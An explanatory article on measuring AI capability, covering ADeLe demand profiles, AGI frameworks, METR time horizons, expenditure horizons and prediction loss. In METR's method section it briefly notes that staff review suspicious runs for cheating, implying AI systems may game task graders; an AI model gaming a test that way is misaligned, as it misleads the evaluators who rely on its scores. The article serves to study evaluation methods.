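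Meta's Llama 3.1 405B has an ability of 4.3 in natural science knowledge. It answered 62% of the 3,785 relevant items correctly. If the test were made harder by repeating each of its 699 level-5 items 500 times, the model's average would fall below 40%, but its ability would stay at 4.3 because its success rate at each level would not change. This is an advantage over a percentage score, which depends on how many easy and hard items the benchmark includes.

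### A medical question worked through

One of the items is a medical question about a 58-year-old man. GPT-4o rated it as follows:

| Level | Demands |
|---|---|
| 5 | Applied sciences, which include medicine |
| 4 | Natural sciences |
| 3 | Verbal comprehension, logical reasoning, atypicality |
| 2 | Attention, picking out relevant information, critical thinking, quantitative reasoning, formal sciences, volume |
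| 1 | Verbal expression, knowing what one knows |
| 0 | Learning and abstraction, other people's minds, spatial reasoning, everyday knowledge, social sciences |

The item's highest demand is level 5, for applied sciences, so a system's answer counts only towards its ability in that field. The item's natural science demand is level 4, but the plot for natural science omits it.

The same ratings help to predict whether a system will get the question right. If System M's 5.5 for medicine is its ability in applied sciences, both of its abilities exceed the question's demands (5 for applied sciences and 3 for logic). System L exceeds the demand for logic but falls 1.5 levels short in applied sciences. With a steepness of 1, the applied science curve gives System M a 62% chance of success and System L an 18% chance. Judging by its profile, System L would probably benefit more from a medical reference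 work than from extra time to reason.

This calculation uses only the largest demand, and the other 17 can matter too.

### Size, step-by-step reasoning and distillation

Zhou and colleagues profiled 15 models from OpenAI, Meta and DeepSeek. Overall accuracy ranged from 10% for Babbage-002, an old OpenAI model, to 84% for OpenAI's o1.

Larger models did better, but the gains shrank as size increased. Among Meta's models, going from 1 to 3 billion parameters raised accuracy from 22% to 38%, while going from 90 to 405 billion raised it only from 65% to 68%. Ability levels flattened out in the same way, and size mattered most for knowledge.

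Reasoning models were stronger than the others in logic, mathematics, and learning and abstraction. They were also better at picking out relevant information and at answering questions about what other people think. The last result surprised the team, but it comes from only about 300 items. The comparison is also flawed because the reasoning models could write up to 16,384 tokens per answer and the others only 2,000, although the team asked the others to reason step by step too. Some of the difference may come from the longer allowance rather than from training.

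Distillation produced something close to a real-life System L. A 14-billion-parameter model distilled from DeepSeek's much larger R1 scored 70% overall, slightly ahead of Llama 3.1 405B at 68%, with about a twenty-ninth of the parameters. The two averages are nearly equal, but distilled models had less knowledge than very large models. They kept much of the benefit in reasoning, even at 7 billion parameters, but did poorly on spatial and physical reasoning, which may need both step-by-step work and a large model.

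### What the benchmarks turned out to measure

The ratings describe benchmarks as well as systems. A benchmark lacks specificity if its items demand abilities it isn't supposed to test, and it lacks sensitivity if its items cover too narrow a range of levels. Microsoft's *Predicting and explaining AI model performance* gives an example of each. The Civil Service Examination benchmark is meant to test logical reasoning but also requires specialised knowledge and metacognition (monitoring one's own thinking). TimeQA is meant to test reasoning about time but has no very easy or very hard questions.

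Differences of this kind may explain some of the disagreement about whether language models can reason. According to Microsoft's *ADeLe*, the same model can score above 90% on one reasoning benchmark and below 15% on a more demanding one. Someone who saw only one of these results would draw the wrong conclusion about the model.

Most of the benchmarks hardly test spatial reasoning or understanding of other people, so ability levels on those scales are much less certain than on scales such as natural science.

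### Predicting success on new items

Zhou and colleagues trained a separate program for each model, called an assessor, to use all the ratings at once. It takes an item's 18 demand levels and the chance of a wrong guess, and estimates the probability that the model will answer correctly. They compared it with two assessors that used the question's text instead: a small Llama model trained further for this purpose, and a simpler program that used a numerical summary of the words.

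The measure of success is AUROC. It is the probability that the assessor gives a higher estimate to a randomly chosen item that the model got right than to one that it got wrong. Guessing at random scores 0.5 and perfect ranking scores 1. These are averages over the 15 models, with more weight for the more accurate ones:

| What the assessor uses | Familiar tasks | New tasks | New benchmarks |
|---|---|---|---|
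| Demand levels | 0.84 | 0.81 | 0.75 |
| Question text, further-trained Llama | 0.84 | 0.79 | 0.69 |
| Question text, summary of words | 0.81 | 0.74 | 0.48 |

On familiar tasks, the demand levels were no better than the trained Llama model, though they took far less compute to use once the ratings existed. They were clearly better on benchmarks left out of the assessor's training, where their estimated probabilities were off by about 4 percentage points on average, compared with 12 for the Llama model.

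Microsoft puts the method's accuracy at about 88% for models such as GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 405B, even on unfamiliar tasks. This looks like a misreading of the two models' AUROC values on familiar tasks, which were 0.88 and 0.87 in the 2025 version of the paper. AUROC is not the percentage of correct predictions, and the values on new benchmarks were lower, at 0.83 and 0.82. For o1, the strongest model, AUROC fell from 0.85 on familiar tasks to 0.71 on new benchmarks. The team attributes this drop to a shortage of items hard enough to make strong models fail. If so, the method works least well for the strongest models, which people most want to know about, at least until someone adds harder items.

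### A language model as annotator

Every profile depends on GPT-4o's ratings. To check them, five of the paper's authors rated 900 items, with three people per item, and met to settle their larger disagreements. The team then compared GPT-4o with this consensus, using the index

agreement = 1 − (variance of the ratings) / (variance expected from random ratings).

The average was 0.86, and researchers usually regard anything above 0.7 as good. However, GPT-4o could still be one level off on a large share of the items. With six levels, random ratings have a variance of about 2.9. Two raters who always differ by exactly one level have a variance of 0.5, so they would score 0.83. Errors in both directions partly cancel when thousands of items go into a curve, but they matter for a prediction about a single item.

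The human raters were hardly independent, since they belonged to the team that wrote the rubrics, and some items were beyond their expertise. *Recent progress on the science of evaluations*, an essay by one of the paper's co-authors, defends using a language model on the grounds that it only has to judge how hard an item is, not solve it. This argument is reasonable for most items but less convincing at the top of the scale, where a model that cannot solve either of two problems may have trouble judging which is harder.

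GPT-4o was also one of the 15 models tested, and it was the most predictable. The likelier reason is how the team cleaned the data, not that GPT-4o rated items by how hard it found them, because it was also the most predictable model for the two assessors that never saw its ratings. The team removed items when two automatic graders disagreed about GPT-4o's answer, which left items on which GPT-4o had clearly succeeded or clearly failed.

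The best evidence for the ratings is that they predict how models from three developers perform on new benchmarks. Ratings that reflected only GPT-4o's quirks would be unlikely to do this.

### Newer profiles and the top of the scale

The Policy Lab's *Tracking AI progress across 18 cognitive dimensions* extends the comparison to 21 models, none of them a Claude model. On every group of scales, at least one model has now passed level 5. Level 5 corresponds to graduate study on most of the knowledge scales and, for volume, to work that would take a competent person at least 16 hours.

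These top ratings are extrapolations, because no item has a rating above 5. Suppose a model gets 80% of level-4 items and 70% of level-5 items right. An S-shaped curve through these two points reaches 50% at level 6.6. With 75% of level-5 items right, the curve would reach 50% at level 8.8. ADeLe limits this sensitivity by adding an imaginary point at level 20, where it assumes every system fails, and giving that point half the total weight in the fit. A rating of 7 therefore means that the model's ability is above the level of most of the test, but the exact number depends heavily on that assumption. Zhou and colleagues propose a second rubric for levels 5 to 10, together with harder items.

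The Lab also points out a problem with uneven profiles. If an item has a demand of 4 for formal science and 3 for natural science, a system with abilities of 6 and 1 will probably fail it because the system knows too little natural science. ADeLe counts this failure against the system's formal science ability, where the demand is highest, and ignores it when estimating natural science ability. The method is therefore least accurate for systems with very uneven abilities, for which a profile should be most useful.

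To compare the models with people, the Lab used 183 questions from TIMSS, an international test of school mathematics and science, and the rates at which 13- and 14-year-olds answered them correctly. It defined a hypothetical student who solves every question that at least 20% of pupils solve and fails all the others. This student is a rough stand-in for a pupil in the top fifth, since real pupils miss some easy questions and get some hard ones right. Models surpassed the hypothetical student between mid-2023 and mid-2024 on every group of scales where the Lab could make the comparison.

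### Scales anchored in human performance

The ADeLe rule that each level should be ten times as rare as the last is an assumption about people, and Romero, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues (2026) tested it in *From Human-Level AI Tales to AI Leveling Human Scales*. They collected items with known human success rates, had GPT-4o's kind of demand ratings made for them, and asked language models to estimate how the whole world's population would do. They then calculated how much rarer success becomes with each level:

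| Scale | Fall in the share of people who succeed, per level |
|---|---|
| Volume | about 32-fold |
| Attention | about 17-fold |
| Metacognition | about 7-fold |
| Knowledge | about 5-fold |
| Comprehension and expression | hardly any |

If these figures are right, the same level can be rarer among people on one scale than on another. Going from level 1 to level 4 would make success about 4,900 times rarer for attention but only about 130 times rarer for knowledge. A system at level 4 on both scales would look balanced, but its attention would be much more unusual among people than its knowledge.

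The figures are shaky, however, because nobody can check the estimates for the world's population. Romero and colleagues could only check how well language models estimated the results of a full sample from those of a subgroup, such as its younger members. On a set of reasoning puzzles, the estimates were off by only 3 to 4 percentage points. On TIMSS they were off by 12 to 16 points, and their correlation with the true rates was about 0.5 to 0.7, lower than the 0.83 for the subgroups' own unadjusted rates. The Policy Lab decided not to rely on the worldwide estimates, which seems wise.

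Other researchers start from human performance and leave out the demand levels. In *Levels of AGI* (2023), Meredith Ringel Morris and colleagues at Google DeepMind proposed six levels of performance for artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI with broadly human abilities. The levels ran from "no AI" to "superhuman", with the middle levels at the 50th, 90th and 99th percentiles of skilled adults. The scheme provided a common vocabulary but no set of tasks, so two evaluators could place the same system at different levels.

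The OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, released a trial version of its AI Capability Indicators in June 2025. The indicators use nine five-level scales and, unlike ADeLe, include vision, handling objects and robotics. Experts placed the AI of late 2024 at level 3 for language, creativity, vision, and knowledge and memory, and at level 2 for the rest, including problem solving and social interaction. These ratings are now two years old. They also describe AI as a whole, so they are useful to a ministry planning education policy but not to someone choosing between two systems.

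### A Definition of AGI and DeepMind's cognitive framework

*A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) defines AGI as an AI that matches or exceeds the versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult. It takes its ten categories from the Cattell–Horn–Carroll theory, which sorts human abilities using decades of test results. The categories are general knowledge, reading and writing, mathematics, on-the-spot reasoning, working memory, storing long-term memories, retrieving them, vision, hearing and speed. Each category is worth up to 10 points, and the total is the AGI score.

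GPT-4 scored 27% and GPT-5 scored 57%. Both models did well on tasks that required only knowledge and badly at storing long-term memories. The scores don't cover models from 2026.

Because the total is a plain sum, a system that could form no new memories at all could still reach 90%. *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI* (2025) proposes a total that penalises imbalance. It uses the generalised mean of n ability scores x₁ to xₙ,

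M(p) = ( (x₁ᵖ + … + xₙᵖ) / n )^(1/p).

The generalized mean M(p) is the ordinary average when p = 1. As p falls, the weakest abilities count for more. For a system that scores 90% in one ability and 10% in another, the ordinary average is 50%, the geometric mean (the limit as p approaches 0) is 30%, and the harmonic mean (p = −1) is 18%. A system that scores 50% in both gets 50% on all three. The proposed measure averages M(p) over a range of values of p. According to *Coherence-Based Measure of AGI*, an online summary, GPT-5 scores about 24% on this measure, compared with an ordinary average of 58%.

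The lower figure is closer to the idea of a versatile adult, who cannot make up for having no memory by being good at mathematics. But it still depends on judging how far one ability can make up for another, and the answer differs from job to job. Poor hearing, for example, hardly matters for a system that checks contracts. For most purposes, the ten separate scores are more useful than either total.

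In March 2026, Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues, most of them at Google DeepMind, published a framework with a different set of ten faculties. Enterprise DNA lists eight basic ones: perception, generation, attention, learning, memory, reasoning, metacognition and executive functions. The other two, problem solving and social cognition, combine several of these.

Google's *Measuring progress toward AGI* proposes testing AI systems on a wide range of private tasks for each faculty, then giving the same tasks to a demographically representative sample of adults. Evaluators then work out where each system falls within the range of human results. For example, a system could be at the 70th percentile for reasoning, meaning it beats 70% of the adults, and at the 20th for social cognition.

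This would fix two common faults in comparisons with people, which often use students or whoever else is easy to recruit and sometimes give people and machines different test items. It is mainly a plan so far, and Google has launched a public competition to design tests for five of the ten faculties. Percentiles also have a ceiling, because two systems that beat everyone in the sample get the same rating even if one is far better.

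### Whether human categories fit machines

The abilities in all of these profiles come from research on people and animals or from everyday ideas about the mind. Critics can object that the abilities of machines may not divide up in the same way. People's skills tend to go together, so testing one skill gives information about others. A person who can solve competition mathematics can also count a row of letters. Dai and Fan's counting test shows that this does not carry over to language models. A scale for quantitative reasoning would probably rate that task as easy, so its users would expect models to succeed.

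Researchers who build ability profiles disagree about which human categories to keep. Hendrycks and colleagues include working memory and speed, while Zhou and colleagues left both out because they considered them uninformative about AI. Speed, for example, is hard to apply to AI because it is fairly stable in a person but changes with an AI system's hardware and effort setting. Ilić and Gignac did not find the four human abilities they expected, which also casts some doubt on using human categories for AI.

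Romero and colleagues reply that most users need a comparison with people. An employer wants to know which tasks a system could take over from staff, and a government wants to know whether it lets people do dangerous work they could not do before. Engineers still measure engines in horsepower, which James Watt defined by comparison with horses, although an engine has nothing like a horse's muscles. Romero and colleagues add that people and language models tend to fail on the same items, at least on simple tasks such as addition and anagrams, where both succeed less often as difficulty rises.

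This is a good argument for using human performance as a unit, but a weaker one for using human faculties as the list of abilities. An employer can compare staff and an AI system on the same sample of work without deciding whether the system has a working memory.

The dispute weakens ADeLe less than it weakens the tests of human faculties, because ADeLe's scales describe what tasks require and make no claim about how a machine is organised inside. The number of scales is still partly a matter of convenience. Zhou and colleagues consider two demands distinct if someone could write an item that is high on one and low on the other. That shows that tasks can differ in these ways, but not that models have 18 separate abilities. When the team kept only the six most informative demands, its predictions were nearly as good as with all 19 numbers.

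## Competence measured by the length of tasks

A length of time is easier to relate to work than an abstract score. An employer can't tell which jobs to give a system from an ability of 4.3 in natural science. METR, a research group in Berkeley that evaluates AI systems, times skilled people on a set of tasks and then works out the task length at which an AI system succeeds in half its attempts. It calls this length the system's 50% time horizon.

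METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that a two-hour horizon refers to how long a task takes a person, not how long the AI system works on it, and that AI systems are usually several times faster on the tasks they complete. A thousand one-hour mathematics problems still count as one-hour tasks, because a thousand people could solve them at the same time. A typical long task is debugging a complex program, where each repair reveals a new fault that makes sense only to someone who remembers the earlier attempts.

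### From a set of tasks to a time horizon

The suite that METR introduced in January 2026 has 228 tasks, mainly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. The shortest take a person a few seconds and the longest more than 20 hours. One programming task is to match incoming payments across time zones and currencies without processing any twice. Human experts needed an average of 23 hours and 37 minutes for it, according to Marcus in *The latest AI scaling graph*.

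METR gets these times by paying professionals to do the tasks as fast as they can, generally with the same instructions and tools as the AI system. It then takes the geometric mean of the times for successful attempts. If one person needs one hour and another needs four, the task counts as two hours long. For tasks without a reliable human time, METR uses an estimate.

METR next connects the model to software that gives it tools, adjusts this set-up on a small group of practice tasks, and runs the system about six to eight times on each task. A program marks each attempt pass or fail. Staff then review suspicious runs for cheating and check that the system was allowed enough computation.

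The last step is to fit a curve to the results:

P(success) = σ( β (log h − log t) ).

Here t is the time a human takes to complete the task, h is the system's 50% horizon and β is the steepness of the curve. Tasks from the same family resemble each other, so METR gives each one a weight of 1/√n, where n is the number of tasks in the family.

METR uses the curve from item response theory, but it measures a task's difficulty by how long the task takes people instead of estimating it from AI systems' scores. It also fits each system separately, so adding a new system doesn't change the others' horizons, whereas it does change their values on the Epoch Capabilities Index. The formula doesn't use release date, compute or model size. But the method assumes that tasks that take people longer are also harder for AI systems.

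Suppose a system has a 50% horizon of 120 minutes and β is 0.6 per doubling of task length, which means using logarithms to base 2. The curve predicts success on 65% of one-hour tasks, 35% of four-hour tasks and 23% of eight-hour tasks. For the 80% horizon, one solves

0.6 × log₂(120/t) = ln(0.8/0.2) ≈ 1.39,

which gives log₂(120/t) ≈ 2.3 and t ≈ 24 minutes. The 80% horizon is therefore only a fifth of the 50% horizon. With METR's natural logarithms, the general formula for a success rate p is h × (1/p − 1)^(1/β).

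A 50% success rate at a given task length is an average, and a model's success rate on individual tasks of that length can be much higher or lower. GPT-5 had a horizon of about 2 hours and 17 minutes in METR's original measurements. On tasks of 90 minutes to 3 hours, it succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on another third and had mixed results on the rest.

### Estimates from 2025 and 2026

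Kwa and colleagues at METR introduced the measure in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025). They combined three sets of tasks, because no existing benchmark was both easy enough for GPT-2 and hard enough for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the newest model in the study. Claude 3.7 Sonnet had a horizon of just under an hour. Leading models' horizons had doubled about every seven months since 2019.

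In January 2026, METR released Time Horizon 1.1, which enlarged the suite from 170 tasks to 228 and the number of tasks of eight hours or more from 14 to 31. Most estimates stayed within their old intervals, but the estimate for GPT-5 rose from 138 minutes to 214, while a late-2023 version of GPT-4 fell from 8.5 minutes to 3.6. With older models lower and newer ones higher, recent growth looked faster:

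| Period | Doubling time, original suite | Doubling time, version 1.1 | Growth per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| From 2019 | 196 days | 196 days (with old estimates for the earliest models) | 3.6-fold on both |
| From 2023 | 165 days | 131 days | 4.6-fold, then 6.9-fold |
| From 2024 | 109 days | 89 days | 10-fold, then 17-fold |

METR re-estimated only 14 of its 33 models, so the two trends do not cover quite the same systems. The revision still shows that changing the tasks can change the growth rate a lot. Both trends also track task length, and competence may grow at a different rate.

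In November 2026, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues published a further update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, with much longer tasks and more open-ended ones. Crediting the news site The Information, Faisal (2026) reports in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* that recent models such as GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the horizon is doubling roughly every 3.6 months, which is about tenfold growth a year.

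The models did worse on tasks that required judgement. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) describes two such tasks. In one, models designed new AI evaluations, and METR's staff considered none of the designs useful. In the other, models graded philosophical arguments and did worse than people.

### Where the tasks run out

METR needs both tasks that a system can do and tasks that it can't to estimate the system's horizon. By early 2026 it had too few of the second kind. METR estimated Claude Opus 4.6's horizon at 12 hours, but the confidence interval ran from 5 to 66 hours, as the journalist Timothy B. Lee (2026) points out in *Why it’s getting harder to measure AI performance*. *AI can do the work. Companies still aren't sure they trust it* reports that Claude Mythos Preview then reached the upper end of the suite, at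 roughly 16 hours. When METR added that model to its chart in May, it warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable.

Another weakness of the long tasks is that most of their lengths are estimates. METR had timed people on only 5 of the 31 tasks of eight hours or more.

In March 2026, METR examined how much its results depended on such choices. It had already found that its fitting procedure mistakenly penalised steep curves, which had raised the 50% horizons of recent models by up to a quarter. But the corrected procedure is sensitive to careless failures on very easy tasks. The curve predicts near-certain success on these tasks, so a few failures count heavily and make the fitted curve shallower. A shallower curve gives a shorter 80% horizon but may give a longer 50% horizon.

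METR demonstrated the effect by replacing Opus 4.6's results on all tasks under 15 minutes with perfect scores. This nearly doubled the model's 80% horizon, as expected, but lowered its 50% horizon, the headline figure, from 12 hours to 9.

Other choices also matter for Opus 4.6:

| Basis of the estimate | 50% horizon | 80% horizon |
|---|---|---|
| All tasks, standard curve | 12 h | about 1 h 10 min |
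| Perfect scores on tasks under 15 minutes | 9 h | over 2 h |
| Private tasks only | 7 h 11 min | about 50 min |
| All tasks, adjusted for errors in task lengths | 7 h 38 min | 1 h 16 min |
| Private tasks only, with the same adjustment | 5 h 20 min | 1 h 1 min |

The drop on private tasks comes almost entirely from five public research-engineering problems on which Opus 4.6 did very well. Anthropic said it had not trained on them, and METR thinks the scores are legitimate. If so, the drop shows how much a few tasks can change the result. For most other models, leaving out the public tasks changes the 50% horizon by no more than about 10%.

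The adjustment for task lengths is more speculative. METR found that 80% of individual human times fell within a factor of about three of a task's true length, and 80% of researchers' estimates within a factor of four. The longest task lengths are probably overestimates, because a task is more likely to rank among the longest if its length is overestimated. METR simulated adding more noise to the lengths, measured how much the horizon rose, and extrapolated back to a suite without noise. It considers a reduction in the horizon of anywhere from 0% to 60% possible.

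Most of the alternatives stay within the published intervals, which is why METR plays down these differences. But most of them also lower the 50% horizons of recent models and hardly change those of older ones, so the intervals are a poor guide to how much the recent trend might flatten.

METR also tried giving every model the same steepness, and this version predicted results on left-out task families better than any of the alternatives. If every model has the same steepness, the 80% horizon is a fixed fraction of the 50% horizon and adds no information about a particular system.

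### Tidy tasks and the people behind the clock

Witkin argues in *Against the METR graph* that the benchmark provides almost no evidence about whether AI will soon replace large numbers of knowledge workers. Much of his case against the tasks comes from METR's own paper. A program must be able to score the answers, so few tasks need value judgements. The system doesn't have to cooperate or compete with anyone, it seldom has to conserve a limited resource, and few tasks penalise mistakes.

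METR accepts most of this. Its researchers found that AI systems did worse on messier tasks, and that success dropped substantially when they judged the work as a whole instead of relying on automatic tests. They also measured horizons in other fields and found similar exponential growth at very different levels. This supports the growth rate but not the level, so a 12-hour horizon in programming is very little guide to how a system would do on 12-hour tasks in accounting.

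Witkin also objects that METR timed a very small and biased sample of its peers. METR describes these people as professionals with about five years of relevant experience, most of whom attended one of the world's top 100 universities. Those credentials address doubts about their skill, but not the objection that they are few and unrepresentative. METR itself considers their times too long for an expert on the job, since they start without knowing the project, like a new employee or a freelancer. Someone who maintains the code every day might finish a "two-hour" task much sooner.

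Marcus calls the premise flawed because METR measures difficulty by human time. In Dai and Fan's counting test, for example, some models that can write complex programs lose count of a row of letters that a person could count in a minute or two. METR concedes that human time is a very imperfect guide to what is difficult for a model. It is still useful on average, since the curve fits only because success falls as tasks get longer. But no one can tell from the horizon which short tasks a system will fail.

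The 50% horizon is a sensible choice for comparing systems because the data are most informative at that point. Few employers would accept a 50% failure rate, however, so the 80% horizon, or results on the work in question, are more useful to a manager. METR publishes 80% horizons but nothing stricter. In the example with a 120-minute horizon, the 99% horizon would be about 36 seconds. Measuring it would take many more very short tasks with almost no faults in them, because even a perfect system could not reach 99% if 2% of the tasks were broken.

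*How to game the METR plot* adds that much of the excitement about AI progress in 2025 rested on just 14 prompts. It also warns that developers can improve a model's horizon, perhaps without meaning to, by training on the tasks' topics, which are public. METR's comparison of public and private tasks can't rule this out, because training on a topic could help with both.

### The expenditure horizon

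A time horizon also does not specify how much the system may spend on a task. The spending limit matters little if the system stops making progress long before it has cost as much as a person. Redwood Research, an AI safety group, estimates that leading models complete tasks at their 50% horizon for roughly 3% of the human cost. The limit becomes important on research problems where more computation and experiments keep improving the result.

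For these problems, METR (2026) proposed an *expenditure horizon* in July, which is the budget at which an AI system and a person achieve the same improvement. The system achieves more on smaller budgets and the person achieves more on larger ones. The measure uses the size of the improvement instead of a pass or fail, so each run yields more information. It also counts the cost of experiments, which was 70 to 90% of the total cost in most of METR's runs.

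METR tried the metric on the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model as fast as possible. Two prolific contributors suggested that a 1% speed-up takes about 16 hours of work, or $2,400 at $150 an hour, which METR rounded to $2,500. METR then let several AI systems spend up to about $10,000 each, starting from a record of about 86 seconds. The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric* reports that the apparent gains of GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 were noise, while GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 gained about 1% and 1.5%. The horizons ranged from $0 to $3,300, compared with an estimated $250,000 of human work on the contest.

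According to METR, people would stop at $3,300 rather than run the system again for another 1.5% because a system finds only certain kinds of improvement, and a second run finds few new ones.

The dollar figures are rough, since they depend on two interviews and an AI model's estimates of the effort behind past improvements. There is also no horizon once a system beats people at every budget. And the expenditure horizon measures value for money more than competence. If the price of computation halved, a system's horizon could change even though it made the same discoveries. The newest models that METR tested were out of date in July, when Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol were available.

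### Predicting time horizons from an index

METR takes at least a week or two to test a model and doesn't test every model, so forecasters often estimate horizons from a capability index. Ho and colleagues' Rosetta Stone paper found an R² of 0.85 between its capability values and METR's time horizons. Naam's *The Real World vs the Graphs* cites a rule of thumb that five points on the Epoch Capabilities Index correspond to one doubling of the 80% horizon. By that rule, the 16 points between GPT-5 and GPT-6 Astra would mean 3.2 doublings, or a ninefold increase.

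The agreement is weaker evidence than the R² suggests. The index includes many programming and agent tasks, so it partly tests the same skills as METR's suite. If developers tune their models for tidy programming problems, both measures will rise even if the models get no better at other work. Both also rise with release date, and any two quantities that rise steadily over the same years will correlate strongly. A harder test would be whether models that do unusually well for their release date on one measure also do so on the other. The older suite provides no reliable horizons beyond 16 hours, so it can't be used to check the rule there.

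### Research tasks inside OpenAI and Google

Companies can avoid artificial tasks by recording how AI systems perform on work their own staff delegate. *Research acceleration* (OpenAI, September 2026) reported that the company's systems became more successful at researchers' tasks between January and July. An AI classifier judged the outcomes, and OpenAI excluded uncertain ones. People stepped in at least once during more than half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks.

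A follow-up in November, also titled OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), gives success rates for work that the systems did on their own. These are enough for a rough estimate of the horizons. If one places the two groups of tasks at 2.8 and 5.7 hours, the geometric midpoints, and draws METR's curve through them, the results are:

| | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Success on tasks of 2 to 4 hours | 23% | 46% |
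| Success on tasks of 4 to 8 hours | 13% | 35% |
| Implied 50% horizon | about 50 minutes | about 2 h 15 min |
| Implied 80% horizon | about 13 minutes | about 16 minutes |

Two points completely determine such a curve, which leaves no data to check its fit. The 80% values are also extrapolations to tasks much shorter than those in the table.

Naam bases his case against METR's chart mainly on a similar comparison. He puts the 80% horizon at about 16 minutes for OpenAI, after allowing for ambiguous tasks and faulty tools, and at 9 minutes for Google. Google's data covers a single period and was published when it released its Gemini Argon model. Estimates based on the capability index were 33 and 41 times as long. He concludes that the benchmark charts are badly misleading about real work and that the gap is growing.

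The gap is large partly because of the comparison Naam chose. His ratios imply benchmark horizons of about nine hours for OpenAI and six for Google, both from the index rather than from METR's tests. The 80% horizon he gives for Claude Mythos Preview, from METR's chart, is four hours, or 15 times OpenAI's figure. Part of the remaining gap may arise because the estimates assume people who work at different speeds. Naam notes that experts in a field may be up to ten times as fast as the people METR timed. If OpenAI's estimates assume a researcher who knows the code, that alone could reduce a 33-fold gap to about threefold, and messier tasks could account for the rest.

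His claim about slow growth depends on the 80% threshold. In the rough calculation above, the 80% horizon grew by less than a third in seven months, but the 50% horizon grew 2.6-fold. Doubling every 3.6 months, as in METR's latest update, would have produced a 3.8-fold increase. Progress on real research tasks was therefore slower than on the benchmark, but it did not stop. The true difference could be smaller, because researchers may have delegated harder tasks as the systems improved. OpenAI warns that the mix of tasks may have changed, according to the Russian article *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026).

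Naam is right that a 12-hour horizon doesn't justify handing over 12 hours of research, and METR says much the same. OpenAI's figures suggest that length isn't the best guide to what one can delegate. In October, the success rate was 11 percentage points lower on tasks of four to eight hours than on tasks of two to four hours. The kind of work made a larger difference, of 54 points, with the systems succeeding at 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs but only 25% of those that involved writing the code that runs finished models.

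## Prediction loss and learning efficiency as measures

Benchmarks and time horizons both require someone to write tasks and score the answers. Before a language model attempts any task, its developer can also measure how well it predicts text. Training already works by improving this measure, so obtaining it takes almost no extra work.

### From probabilities to loss

As a model reads a passage, it gives a probability to every token that could come next. If p₁ to p_N are the probabilities it gave to the N tokens that did come next, its prediction loss is

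loss = −(ln p₁ + ln p₂ + … + ln p_N) / N.

Suppose a model gives the three tokens in a passage probabilities of 50%, 25% and 2%. Their negative natural logarithms are 0.69, 1.39 and 3.91, so the average loss is 2.0 nats per token (a nat is the unit for natural logarithms). The third token accounts for almost two-thirds of the total because the loss rises steeply as the probability given to the actual token approaches zero.

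Perplexity is e raised to the power of the loss, so "log-perplexity" is another name for the loss. A loss of 2 gives a perplexity of about 7.4, which means that the model was as uncertain as if it were choosing among 7.4 equally likely tokens. Developers calculate the loss on held-out text, which they keep out of training so that the model can't have memorised it.

The loss also measures how well a model can compress text, because better predictions allow a smaller file. A program can use the model's probabilities to store a token of probability p in about −log₂ p bits, so a loss of 2.0 nats per token corresponds to about 2.9 bits per token.

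### The equal-loss argument

The case for using loss to measure competence is that models with the same loss tend to do equally well on tasks, regardless of how much compute was used to train them. Du and colleagues tested this in *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024). They trained models with 1.5, 6 and 32 billion parameters on the same text and tested versions saved at different points in training on 12 sets of tasks in English and Chinese. When a small model trained for a long time and a large one stopped early had the same loss, their scores were about the same.

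On some tasks, including MMLU and school arithmetic, the models stayed near chance until the loss fell to about 2.2 and improved steadily after that. Researchers had described such abilities as emerging suddenly at a certain model size. Du and colleagues proposed defining them by loss instead, calling an ability emergent if models lack it until their loss falls below some threshold.

All of these models shared one tokeniser (the software that cuts text into tokens), one design and one body of training text. *Compression Represents Intelligence Linearly* (Huang et al., 2024) dropped that restriction and measured how well about 30 public models from different organisations compressed recent web text, program code and mathematical papers. In each area, the average benchmark score fell in a nearly straight line as bits per character rose, with a correlation of about −0.95. Some of that correlation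 must come from large models being better at both compression and the benchmarks. The comparison of large and small models at equal loss avoids this problem, so the two studies together provide stronger evidence than either does alone.

Loss also has practical advantages. A million tokens of held-out text yield a million scored predictions without graders, and a model too weak to solve any problem on a hard benchmark still has a loss. A developer can also use loss to compare training methods that use very different amounts of compute. *>10x More Efficient Pretraining* (2026), from the AI company Magic, describes a base model that matches DeepSeek V4 Pro Base with about a fiftieth of the training compute, so a ranking by compute would place the two models far apart.

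### OpenAI's loss curve

Leading developers had long kept their loss figures secret, until OpenAI published *Perplexity and Intelligence* in November 2026. In it, the company's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, argued that loss should become a shared metric for the industry. He thinks that pre-training creates a model's abilities and that later training mostly draws them out. On held-out code from OpenAI's own codebase, GPT-3.5 had a loss of about 0.99 and GPT-4 about 0.91. At about 0.76, a model began to solve open problems in mathematics. If these losses use natural logarithms, the typical (geometric mean) probability that the models assigned to the correct token rose from 37% to 40% and then to 47%.

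Pachocki says nobody could have known beforehand which abilities would appear at which loss. He expects new ones to appear as loss falls from 0.70 to 0.68, but doesn't know what they will be. So even if loss ranks models correctly, task results are still needed to tell what a model with a given loss can do.

*Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra and Denain, 2026), an analysis for METR, fitted two connected straight lines to the 13 models in OpenAI's data. The loss fell by 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by 0.156 a year afterwards, 7.1 times as fast. Going from 0.76 to 0.70 would take nearly three years at the earlier rate and about five months at the later one.

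The factor of seven depends on which lines are chosen. METR's range is now four to ten, according to the Swedish news site Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026). The earlier line also averages two quite different periods, because the loss dropped by 0.08 from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4 and then hardly moved for years.

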